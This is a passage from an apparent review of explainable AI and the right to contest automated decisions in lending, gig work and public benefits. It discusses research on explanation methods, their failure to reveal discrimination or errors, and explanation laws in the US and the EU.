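Edwards and Veale would focus less on individual rights and more on helping regulators, charities and other watchdogs examine whole systems for accuracy and bias. Bordt and colleagues add that anyone able to check a lender's explanations no longer needs them. To check whether the explanations match the model, an examiner has to run test cases through it and look at the results. With the same access, she could use data the lender did not choose to test directly whether women get lower scores than men with the same finances.

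This is a good answer to fairwashing, but it does not help an applicant whose own record is wrong. Bordt and colleagues also accept that researchers do not yet know which legal questions an examiner could settle this way.

Outside experts with the source code and training data could also check whether the lender had rigged its explanation software, and could retrain the model with different settings. They still could not say which of several reasonable explanations was correct, and an examiner may not be able to afford this work. The list of comparable scores that the expert in CK's case proposed would be a cheaper check.

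Penalties for false explanations would deter a lender from blaming a low income that its model never considered. They would do much less to stop a bank from telling an applicant, truthfully, that twice the income would have been enough. Lawmakers could limit a bank's choice among true explanations by fixing the explanation method and the comparison group in advance. John-Mathews considers a similar option, in which public institutions define interpretability and auditors test for it. Alternatively, developers could test explanations with a planted case of discrimination and make sure that people of every background notice it. Martens and colleagues favour requiring developers to tell regulators about the risks of their explanations beforehand.

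In *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*, Bates, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) take up Ananny and Crawford's criticism more constructively. They propose that people who describe public-sector systems write accounts that are relevant and useful to different sections of the public.

Even the critics would keep the individual right. *Enslaving the Algorithm* gives rights "a firm place in the toolbox", alongside impact assessments and judicial review. An explanation, however selective, commits the lender to a statement that other people can test. If the applicant raises her income to £28,000 and the lender refuses her again with nothing else changed, its first letter becomes evidence against it. *Accuracy is not all you need!* argues that contesting decisions can also improve a system over time, because explanations help an organisation change the right thing. One letter may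 not be enough for that, but an ombudsman or a consumer group that collected hundreds could look for contradictions and ask the lender to explain them.

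## Whether explanations reveal unfair or mistaken decisions

Even an honest lender may give explanations that fail to reveal what is wrong with its decisions. The software that generates the explanations may describe the lender's model inaccurately. An accurate description may still leave an applicant unable to tell whether the lender discriminated against her or made a mistake about her. People who want explanations for accountability need them to reveal both discrimination and mistakes.

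### Whether an explanation describes the model

Researchers have invented many ways to draw saliency maps, the highlighted pictures that Rudin criticised, and have often judged the maps by eye. A map that traces the outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of why a network recognised a bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the network at all.

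In one test, the researchers replaced the numbers a network had learned with random ones, layer by layer, and drew a new map each time. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures before training a network, so that it memorised wrong answers and could only guess the labels of new pictures. If a map shows what a network has learned, both changes should alter it greatly.

Some maps changed, including the simplest kind, which shows how much the network's score would move if each pixel changed slightly. But a method called Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same map however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Its maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a model or training data. With another method, Integrated Gradients, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers randomized several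 layers, because the method multiplies its results by the picture itself. However, the pixels that counted for and against the answer no longer matched the original map.

Later research made these failures look less serious. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When researchers made pictures of several objects and trained networks to identify only one of them, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that some measurements in the original tests detected a change between two maps that looked much the same to a person. Nobody knows what the correct map of an ordinary photograph would look like, so a method that passes these tests may still be wrong.

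Lenders mostly work with data in tables, where the problem is that different methods explain the same decision differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described a refused loan for which one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another as a reason against it.

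Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four sets of data. One of their measures was the share of the most important factors that two explanations have in common:

agreement = (number of factors in both top-k lists) / k

On criminal records from Florida, the methods agreed somewhat more by this measure than by most others. But those records contain only seven factors, so any two lists of five must share at least three, and agreement can't fall below 60%. The order of the factors is more revealing. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked some defendants' factors in partly reversed order. The methods generally disagreed more about German credit applicants, whose records contain 20 factors. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position.

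The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen academics and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

LIME and Shapley values make different comparisons, so they can disagree without either being wrong. LIME shows that more income would raise the refused loan applicant's score, while the Shapley values show that her present income lowered it, and both are true. The data scientists in the interviews would probably have called this a contradiction. Some contradictions are real errors, however, and someone who resolves them by choosing a favourite method will not find out which ones.

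*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Applicants would then receive fewer conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### How a list of factors can hide discrimination

Even a faithful explanation may not show whether a model is fair. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) collected 175 articles that link explanation to fairness and found seven typical claims. According to these claims, explanations help achieve fairness in general, measure unfairness, find its causes and reduce it. Explanations are also said to make a system seem fairer, help people judge whether it is fair, and let them build their own ideas of fairness into it.

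Deck and colleagues found many of the claims too vague to test. For example, the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describes explainability as the capacity to "reach and guarantee fairness" in models. The three readable rules for predicting rearrest did not guarantee fairness, since by one measure they were no fairer than COMPAS.

Explanations sometimes expose a problem. Baker and Xiang cite research on models that predicted whether young offenders would offend again. LIME showed that the models relied largely on fixed facts about the offenders when these were available.

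A common way to look for unfairness is to check how much weight a model gives to a sensitive fact such as sex or ethnicity. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), most researchers using explanations to look for bias in language software relied on methods that assign such weights. A low weight does not guarantee that the model approves each group equally often, because other facts may carry the same information, but some of the articles in Deck's review assume that it does.

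Suppose another lender's model never uses ethnicity. It scores 200 applicants with the same income and no missed payments, which would give each of them 55%. But it subtracts 10 points for living in the south of the city, so with an approval threshold of 50%, it approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south.

| | Live in the north | Live in the south | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
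| Group A (100 people) | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Group B (100 people) | 20 | 80 | 20% |

The average score is 50%, so a chart of Shapley values would show a refused applicant that her postcode lowered her score by 5 points and that nothing else made any difference. The chart would describe the model accurately, but it would not mention ethnicity or show that the lender approves one group four times as often as the other. The lender or a regulator could discover this by comparing approval rates, if somebody had recorded the applicants' ethnicity.

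The table alone is not enough to tell whether the lender is acting unfairly. If people in the south repay just as often, the deduction is a mistake. If they repay less often, perhaps because of past discrimination in hiring, people will disagree about whether a lender may take that into account. Deck and colleagues complain that researchers studying explanation and fairness rarely say which view they take.

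A high weight on a sensitive fact does not prove unfairness either. They give the example of a model that uses test scores to predict how students will do at college. Some students can afford coaching and a second attempt, so the same score may mean different things for different groups. A model that takes the group into account may be fairer than one that ignores it, and removing the sensitive fact may leave a model that works best for the majority.

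Explanations can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that researchers should study this as a separate kind of unfairness. It also notes that a post-hoc method that can only query a black-box model cannot reliably certify that the model is fair.

### Whether people notice unfairness

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Reuben Binns and his co-authors compared how four styles of explaining a decision affect people's sense of justice. One style listed the influence of each factor, another stated what changes would have reversed the decision, a third described the most similar past case, and the fourth gave statistics about people in the same demographic groups.

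In an online experiment, 325 people each saw either one style of explanation throughout or no explanation. The researchers could not detect any effect of style, though the much larger differences between scenarios may have hidden one. Style had a detectable effect only in a second experiment, in which 65 people compared all four styles. A real applicant usually receives only one explanation, so the first experiment is probably the better guide to practice.

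The team also interviewed 19 people as they read the cases. One approved of a loan refusal because, according to the explanation, a higher income or a smaller loan would have been enough. Telling people what would have changed a decision may therefore make it seem fair without giving any evidence that it was right. These studies could not test whether people recognise discrimination, because the decisions were invented and the researchers had not made some fair and others unfair.

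Other experiments come closer to such a test. In 2019 Jonathan Dodge and colleagues tried the same four styles of explanation on predictions of reoffending. Their results suggest that some styles are better at exposing problems with the whole model and others at exposing inconsistent treatment of particular people.

A 2024 experiment by Navita Goyal and colleagues tested direct bias and bias through a proxy separately. Explanations helped participants notice bias when the model used a protected fact, but not when it used a proxy. Explanations also tended to make participants agree more with the biased model, whichever kind of bias it had. Participants recognised the unfairness more often and made fairer decisions when the researchers told them how the proxy was related to the protected fact. The applicant in the south of the city would need similar help, such as a note on who lives there.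 John-Mathews's loan study tested only direct bias, the easier case, because its charts named gender.

A company should not treat a rise in perceived fairness as a success in itself. Deck and colleagues quote a review which found that perceived fairness fell when explanations helped people understand a bias. If a system is biased, a good explanation should make it seem less fair.

### What it means for a refusal to be wrong

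Proxies matter most to people concerned with whole groups, while an applicant who thinks the lender has misjudged her wants to know what would reverse her own refusal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to answer this question mathematically in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*.

Recourse differs from contestability. Someone who seeks recourse after being refused a loan accepts the lender's assessment of her. If she finds a better-paid job, she becomes more likely to repay the loan as well as more likely to get it. Someone who contests the refusal claims that she would have repaid the loan all along, so only the decision needs to change.

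They then distinguish two ways in which a decision can be correct. It is normatively correct if it matches what the lender wants to know, which means that the applicant gets the loan if she would repay it and is turned down if she would not. But lenders cannot see the future, so they accept some risk of error and rely on probabilities. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from the applicant's true chance of repaying, given the kinds of facts the lender uses. On that standard the lender should approve her if

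p(x) > τ

where x stands for the true facts about her, p(x) is the share of people with those facts who repay, and τ is the lender's threshold. In practice it approves her if

p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ stands for the facts on file and p̂ is the model's estimate. An epistemic mistake can therefore come from a bad model or from bad data.

Suppose that the lender approves only applicants with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and that 460 out of every 1,000 people with the refused applicant's income and payment record repay their loans. The refusal is then epistemically correct, even if she would have repaid. If 530 out of 1,000 repay and the model wrongly estimated 46%, the refusal is epistemically wrong, whether or not she would have repaid.

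"Correct" here means correct by the lender's own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside whether those standards are fair, because they expect most disputes to end in negotiation and think a lender will find it hard to reject an argument based on its own principles.

### Why explanations show only an error somewhere nearby

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could contest decisions by checking the explanations against their own intuitions about what makes sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examine what such a check would prove if those intuitions were right.

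People generally expect two very similar applicants to get the same decision. A counterfactual explanation can show that a model violates this expectation. Freiesleben's team trained a model on German credit records and found that it rejected an application to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted it if the amount had been 1,382. The result is also strange because a larger loan should be harder to get.

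The lender's model might behave like this with income, refusing the applicant at £24,000 but approving her at £24,100. If she should get the same decision at both incomes, the model must be wrong at one of them, but the explanation does not show which. Her true chance of repaying may be about 46% at either income, in which case the refusal is correct and the model's mistake is to approve similar applicants who earn £24,100.

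LIME provides weaker evidence. Suppose it reports that a higher income lowers the scores of people like her, when a higher income ought to raise them. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the model must then misjudge the chances of someone like her, as long as LIME's simple formula fits the model closely enough, meaning that the formula's mean squared error is smaller than the variance of income's contribution to it. Every decision may still be right. For example, a model that gives one person 40% when her true chance is 45%, and a slightly richer person 38% when his is 46%, gets the effect of income backwards but correctly refuses them both. If the formula fits badly, the applicant has a different problem because, as Leonelli points out, anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model and not the model itself.

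Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME, looks for a rule that almost guarantees the model's decision. In the German data, one model refused everyone whose current account had a low status value and who wanted to borrow for more than 31 months. A bank employee might believe that people with substantial savings should be approved even for loans that long. If the employee is right and enough people with such savings also meet the rule's conditions, the model must be wrongly refusing some of them. This does not help an applicant who has no savings. An applicant with substantial savings could argue that her own refusal is wrong, but she would not need the rule to do so.

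The intuitions may also be mistaken. A bank may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and a very high income can come with irregular earnings that make repayment less likely. Almost every model makes some errors, so even a sound intuition is weak evidence about a particular loan refusal.

| What the applicant shows | Meaning | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
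| The decision is normatively wrong | She would have repaid | Facts the model did not consider |
| The decision is epistemically wrong | Her true chance of repaying is above the threshold | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| A decision nearby is wrong | The model misjudges somebody like her | A counterfactual or Anchors, with a sound intuition |
| A score nearby is wrong | The model's estimate for somebody like her is inaccurate | LIME, with a sound intuition |

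These theorems are about what explanations can prove. A strange counterfactual could still be evidence of an error in the applicant's own case, which may be enough to persuade someone to review the decision.

### Evidence that could overturn the refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of stronger evidence, one of which comes from other models. Lenders usually choose one model from a Rashomon set, the group of equally good models in which Rudin hopes to find a readable one. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that these models often disagree about individuals.

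Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models that differ only in minor design choices, and 62 refuse the applicant while 38 approve her. Nobody knows which decision is correct, but only one of them can be. If she should get the loan, 62 models are wrong, and if she should not, 38 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 38% chance of being wrong about her. In general,

chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

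This disagreement is good evidence that the lender's method is unreliable in her case, but it does not prove that she should get the loan, since most of the models still refuse her. Agreement among all 100 models would not show that the method is reliable, because they may all be wrong. The lender would have to choose the models without looking at her application, or it could pick ones that happened to agree.

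She has a much stronger case if the lender used wrong data. If the missed payment on her file belongs to someone else, her corrected score is 57% and she should have got the loan. This assumes that the model is right about the corrected facts, which the lender can hardly deny while relying on the model. If her income were really £26,000 and the missed payment were hers, her score would rise to only about 48%, which is still too low. To find out which errors matter, she needs to see the data the lender used and try a limited number of corrections on the model.

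She might also have evidence that the model never considers, such as ten years of paying her rent on time. If 60% of people with her income, payment record and rental history repay their loans, the refusal would be correct on the facts the lender used but wrong once her rental history is included. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this with a student accused of cheating who produces her earlier drafts. They prove that taking more evidence into account never increases the average number of wrong decisions based on ideal predictions, and may reduce it.

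That result is less helpful in practice, because lenders do not have ideal predictions for every document an applicant might send. Someone at the lender has to judge how much weight to give ten years of rent payments. Applicants will also tend to send only favourable evidence, whereas the theorem assumes that the lender learns the extra facts whether they are good or bad. Some refusals cannot be corrected at the time. If all the evidence suggests that an applicant will default, nobody can know that she will win the lottery and be able to repay.

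Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this information when a decision is fully automated. They acknowledge that supplying it could be expensive and reveal trade secrets, but question whether a company that cannot help people challenge a decision should automate it at all.

### Starting a review or winning it

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues are mainly interested in the second, higher standard. Huang and Grote define contestability by the first, under which an applicant need only show a serious possibility of error. By that standard, a strange counterfactual might be enough to get a person to review the applicant's refusal, even if it proves nothing about that refusal.

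The two papers also assume different relationships between the lender and the applicant. In Freiesleben's account, the lender and the applicant both want loans to go to people who will repay them. Huang and Grote expect the lender to resist admitting a mistake, because it could lose trust or money, and they worry that it will choose which counterfactuals to disclose.

They also include discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. Suppose a rejected job applicant called Kenji would have been hired with one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if he were white. The extra year may count as the smaller change, but Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race. Advice about recourse would normally leave race out, just as the counterfactuals in John-Mathews's study left out gender.

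Checking for discrimination in this way takes many counterfactuals, because characteristics must be changed together as well as separately. A model might reject a black woman, a white woman and a black man but accept a white man with the same record. Checking every combination takes three counterfactuals for two characteristics and 31 for five. Even a complete set would miss the discrimination in the postcode example, where changing only the applicant's ethnicity would leave her score at 45%.

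Huang and Grote are more hopeful that a counterfactual can help someone who knows why the model is wrong about him. They imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to suffer from chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have rated his risk as low if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern makes sense for most people, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. His diagnosis is an overlooked fact in Freiesleben's terms, and he can see from the counterfactual that he should bring it up. He can do this only because he knows a good deal about nutrition and his own illness.

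Counterfactuals do not reliably reveal wrong data. The lender could truthfully give the refused loan applicant either of two counterfactuals, one about earning £28,000 and one about the missed payment. Only the second would alert her to a payment that was not hers. Both papers recommend the simpler solution of letting people check the data on file.

Huang and Grote also agree that people should be able to put their own questions to the model, but they would limit the number, since enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private information about others. Because applicants may not know which questions to ask, they take up Vredenburgh's idea of giving each applicant an expert case worker. This would cost far more than an automatic counterfactual, and they leave open how much extra cost is reasonable.

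## Explanation rules in lending, work and public benefits

Lenders, employers and welfare offices should find it easier than most organisations to explain their decisions, because each decision is about one identifiable person and depends largely on records, and someone in the organisation can usually reconsider it. Lawmakers have therefore written their most specific explanation rules for these settings. How much the rules help depends on whether the person learns about the decision and can act on the explanation.

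### American refusal notices

American lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s. Many use a sample form from Regulation B and tick entries such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The official commentary on the regulation advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short, so a lender could still send the misleading notice that Taylor warned about in 1980.

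A scoring system may contain dozens of factors, and the lender has to choose which to report. Among other methods, the commentary allows the lender to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed. Suppose the lender in the earlier example used a scorecard with a pass mark of 43 points, and the refused applicant got 32.

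| | Income | Payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Her points | 20 | 12 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 24 |
| Her shortfall | 10 | **12** |
| Average of those who just passed | 27 | 17 |
| Her shortfall | **7** | 5 |

Her main problem is her payment record under the first comparison and her income under the second. The lender may lawfully give either answer. With only two factors, the lender would report both, but with 30, the choice of comparison can determine which factors appear in the letter.

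The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency now responsible for the regulation, applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In May 2022 it stated that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by saying that its model is too complex to understand. A lender may not use a model if it cannot give specific and accurate reasons for the model's refusals. The bureau added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A lender that took this seriously had a strong reason to follow Rudin's advice, although the bureau did not ban black boxes.

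In September 2023 the bureau warned lenders against just ticking the closest reason on the sample form. If a lender's model rejects an applicant because of her occupation, "insufficient income" is probably the wrong reason to give. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" is too vague.

The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars only interpreted the law, and Congress has not changed the duty to give specific reasons. A borrower can still argue in court that using a complex model does not excuse a lender from that duty, but she can no longer cite the circulars as the bureau's current view, and lenders have less reason to expect the bureau to enforce that position.

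### Whether the notices help

There is little direct evidence of how often a notice helps someone get a loan. A notice that mentions a missed payment can prompt someone to check their credit report for errors. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, about 1,000 people reviewed their credit reports with an adviser. Roughly a quarter found an error that might affect their score, and about one in twenty had a correction large enough to move them into a better risk category. But refused applicants don't get this expert help, so the study doesn't show how often they correct such errors themselves.

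Some evidence about recourse comes from an experiment by Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman with more than 400,000 American student-loan borrowers. Those who received regular messages saying they could look up their credit score were slightly less likely to fall behind on their payments. Information about credit can therefore change behaviour, although these borrowers were not responding to a refusal.

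Lenders also need software that correctly identifies the reasons for a refusal. In 2022, Stanford researchers working with the non-profit FinRegLab tested tools from seven companies on credit models. Some tools reliably found the factors that mattered to a refusal, but none was best at every task. A lender would have to test a tool on its own model before relying on it.

The Apple Card dispute involved credit decisions that the notice rules did not cover. In November 2019, customers complained that the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, had given women much lower credit limits than their husbands. Customer service staff could not explain the difference. Because the bank had approved these women, though for less than they expected, it did not owe them the statement of reasons that a refusal requires. New York's financial regulator then examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful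 discrimination. The bank could point to differences in credit history and debt between the spouses who complained.

Prompt explanations might have prevented much of the anger at the bank, and they would have shown the women which parts of their records to improve. But they could not have established whether the bank discriminated against women, because the regulator needed other applicants' records to determine that.

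### Europe's new rule for consumer credit

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000. When a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation. Górski notes that this explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own point of view and ask a person to review the assessment.

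Because the Directive uses the word "involves," the consumer gets an explanation even if a loan officer reads the model's score before refusing the loan. The GDPR's protection against automated decisions, by contrast, depends on whether the decision was fully automated, a question that SCHUFA only partly settled.

The Directive also limits what a lender may consider. The assessment must use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, in proportion to the size and risks of the loan. A lender that deducted points because someone applied on a Tuesday would struggle to satisfy this rule, even if it explained the deduction clearly. The American notice requirement has no such limit. Lenders must disclose a strange factor like this one, but only other laws or public embarrassment might stop them from using it.

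An American lender, however, must at least tell every refused applicant that she is entitled to the reasons, whereas a European consumer has to know that automated processing took place and ask about it. The Directive tries to solve this by requiring lenders to mention the processing and the right to human review when they refuse an application. It is too early to say how well this works, because the rule is only weeks old and depends on national laws.

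### Drivers suspended by software

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola take their instructions from an app that sets fares, assigns trips and can lock them out. Several drivers from Britain and Portugal sued both companies in Amsterdam under the GDPR, with help from a drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. Some had lost their accounts after Uber's software linked them to fraud, and they wanted to know what they were accused of doing.

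In 2021 the first court mostly sided with Uber, partly because it accepted that staff had reviewed the decisions, but it ordered Ola to explain automatic deductions from drivers' earnings. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further. It found that human involvement in some of Uber's deactivations was little more than symbolic, and that Uber had to explain those decisions as well as how its software set fares and assigned trips. Both companies had argued that disclosure would help cheats or reveal trade secrets. Six months later, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give two drivers the information they had won the right to see.

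French drivers complained instead to the CNIL, the regulator created by France's 1978 data law. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes how the association Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed a collective complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch data protection authority took over the investigation, and in August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000.

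The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the Dutch authority's two findings against Uber. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings without human involvement, which broke the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions. It also failed to tell drivers enough about the process. The Dutch authority says Uber has since stopped both violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

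According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the authority says that software sometimes permanently shut out drivers with low ratings. Uber replies that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions and other years. A Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data is preparing a compensation claim.

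A driver whose account was closed because of low ratings needed someone to consider, before he lost his income, whether a few passengers had rated him unfairly. He could understand the reason for the closure without a tool such as SHAP. Knowing the reason was more useful to a driver suspected of fraud. An apparently unnecessary detour could trigger a suspension, and a driver who knew which trip was in question could have shown that the road was closed. In either case, an explanation was useful only if someone with authority would listen to the driver's reply.

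As *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes, European data protection authorities have long said that human involvement in automated decision-making must be more than "a token review". The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to put into national law, applies the same idea to gig work. Under the Directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also ask for an explanation and a review of decisions that software only supported.

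### Explaining the system to all the workers

A driver who gets an explanation still can't tell whether the app treats others differently. In *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, published in March 2026, the campaign group Privacy International asks companies to keep a public register of every algorithm that affects how people get work, what they earn and whether they keep their jobs.

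Each entry would state in plain language what the algorithm is for, why the company chose it over other options, and whether it decides or only advises. It would list the data the algorithm uses, where they come from and how much each item matters, even if only as high, medium or low. If a company listed an item such as "risk score", it would have to explain how it calculates the score. If a model uses patterns that nobody can describe in human terms, the company would have to say so, explain how it built and audits the system, and perhaps publish examples of similar inputs that led to different results.

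This is transparency in the broad sense, meant mainly for workers and their representatives. Privacy International hopes that workers who share an understanding of how the company manages them can bargain over it. Privacy International would also require companies to have a person who checks each decision or can review it, and to state in the register how much authority and training the reviewers have. That information would have helped the Amsterdam judges, who had to work out whether Uber's reviewers played any real part in its decisions.

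A driver would learn little about his own suspension from a register entry such as "Customer ratings: high importance", so workers would still need individual reasons. Because a company writes its own entry, someone independent would also have to compare the register with the software. Privacy International itself calls transparency a necessary step but "not a silver bullet".

### SyRI and the people who did not know they had been scored

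Explanation rules usually assume that somebody has received a decision and can ask about it. This was often untrue of SyRI (System Risk Indication), a Dutch government system for detecting fraud. It combined work, tax, debt, housing, benefits and other records, and flagged people for possible investigation. Authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The government did not have to notify the people it flagged, and it kept the risk model and its indicators secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to them.

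Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But without access to the model or the indicators, neither they nor the people SyRI flagged could verify how it worked. The judges also could not tell whether the state had done enough to avoid discrimination, which was a real risk because SyRI was used only in poor areas.

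The court objected that the law provided too few safeguards and too little openness for anyone, including a judge, to check the system. It did not require the government to give every resident an individual explanation, such as a LIME chart. Even a perfect explanation on request would have been of little use to residents who did not know they were on a list. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.

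### What explanation could have changed in the childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority did much more harm in its handling of childcare benefits. Over more than a decade, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Families lost homes and jobs. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all contributed to the harm, and the government resigned the following month.

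From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to give benefit applications a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no information about why the model had picked out an application. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority.

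Explanations could have helped both officials and parents. An official who saw that nationality had raised the score might have objected, or at least not taken the score as evidence of fraud. A parent who learned this could have complained of discrimination years earlier. Many parents never found out which document or payment was at issue, and some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. A plain statement such as "we have no proof that you paid the nursery in March" would have let them send a receipt.

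The model only selected which parents to check. How much they had to repay depended on how officials and judges read the law. Suppose a parent received €10,000 towards childcare that cost €12,000, and could prove that she had paid €1,500 of her own €2,000 share. Under the strict reading, she could lose the entire €10,000 because of the missing €500. Even with an accurate explanation of this, she would still have owed the money. The country's highest administrative court upheld this approach until October 2019, so for most of the period she would probably have lost an appeal too.

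It took years before lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament argued in public that the rule was unreasonable. Explanation might have shortened the scandal, but it could not have replaced a fairer rule or courts willing to question the old one.

### General rules in the EU and Colorado

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is one of two newer laws that cover lending, work and public benefits. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, even if the decision is not fully automated. The list includes systems used for credit scoring, hiring, managing workers, and granting or reclaiming public benefits. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

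These rules have gaps. Being put on a list for investigation, as with SyRI, may not count as a decision with significant effects. Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive covers it. But the exception holds only "to the extent" that the other law provides the right, so a court could still apply Article 86 to cases the other law leaves out, such as a loan too large for the Directive.

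The date when Article 86 begins to apply is hard to determine. The AI Act was due to take general effect on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed parts of it on the grounds that delays to technical standards and national supervision had made compliance harder than expected. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit assessment moved to 2 December 2027.

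The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. On a plain reading, people have therefore had the right since August 2026. But the rule that makes the listed systems "high-risk" is in one of the postponed sections, so a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list. The amendment does not explicitly settle the point, so a court may have to.

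In the United States, Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The new statute is due to apply from January 2027 and covers important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, when automated technology materially influences them. After an adverse decision, the organisation must describe in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. People can correct wrong personal data and ask for human review. If someone's file includes another person's missed payment, the right to correct it is more useful to her than a general account of the system's role.

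| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can get | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit, with or without software | The specific main reasons | Reasons required since 1977 |
| GDPR | Significant, fully automated decisions | An account of the logic; usually human intervention and a chance to contest | Since May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation and human review | Since November 2026 |
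| Platform Work Directive | Decisions that platforms take or support with software | An explanation, written reasons for suspension, and review | National laws due by December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant harmful decisions based on listed high-risk systems | The system's role and the decision's main elements | August 2026 or December 2027 |
| Colorado's 2026 statute | Important decisions that technology materially influences | A plain description, correction and human review | From January 2027 |

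Most of the newer laws apply even when a decision is not fully automated. The GDPR's rules lacked this breadth, so organisations could avoid them by adding a human reviewer. Rijo notes that Britain, by contrast, has allowed most significant automated decisions since February 2026, subject to safeguards.

### When the evidence is somewhere else

All these laws put the main duty on the organisation that deals with the person, and that organisation often did not build the model. Suppose the lender buys its scores from a credit agency and receives only the 46%. The lender has to tell the applicant why it refused her, but it knows only that her score was below 50%, which Regulation B does not accept as a reason. The agency knows how it calculated the score, but it did not refuse her and may not know about the 50% threshold.

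In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Jankov and Piernot argue that EU law has become better at identifying who owes an explanation than at making sure they can give one. A single decision may involve a software supplier, a cloud service, a company that provides the underlying AI model, and the user's own rules. Businesses often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved, or the thresholds in force. Suppliers also update their models, so the model used to refuse an applicant in the spring may no longer exist when she complains in the autumn.

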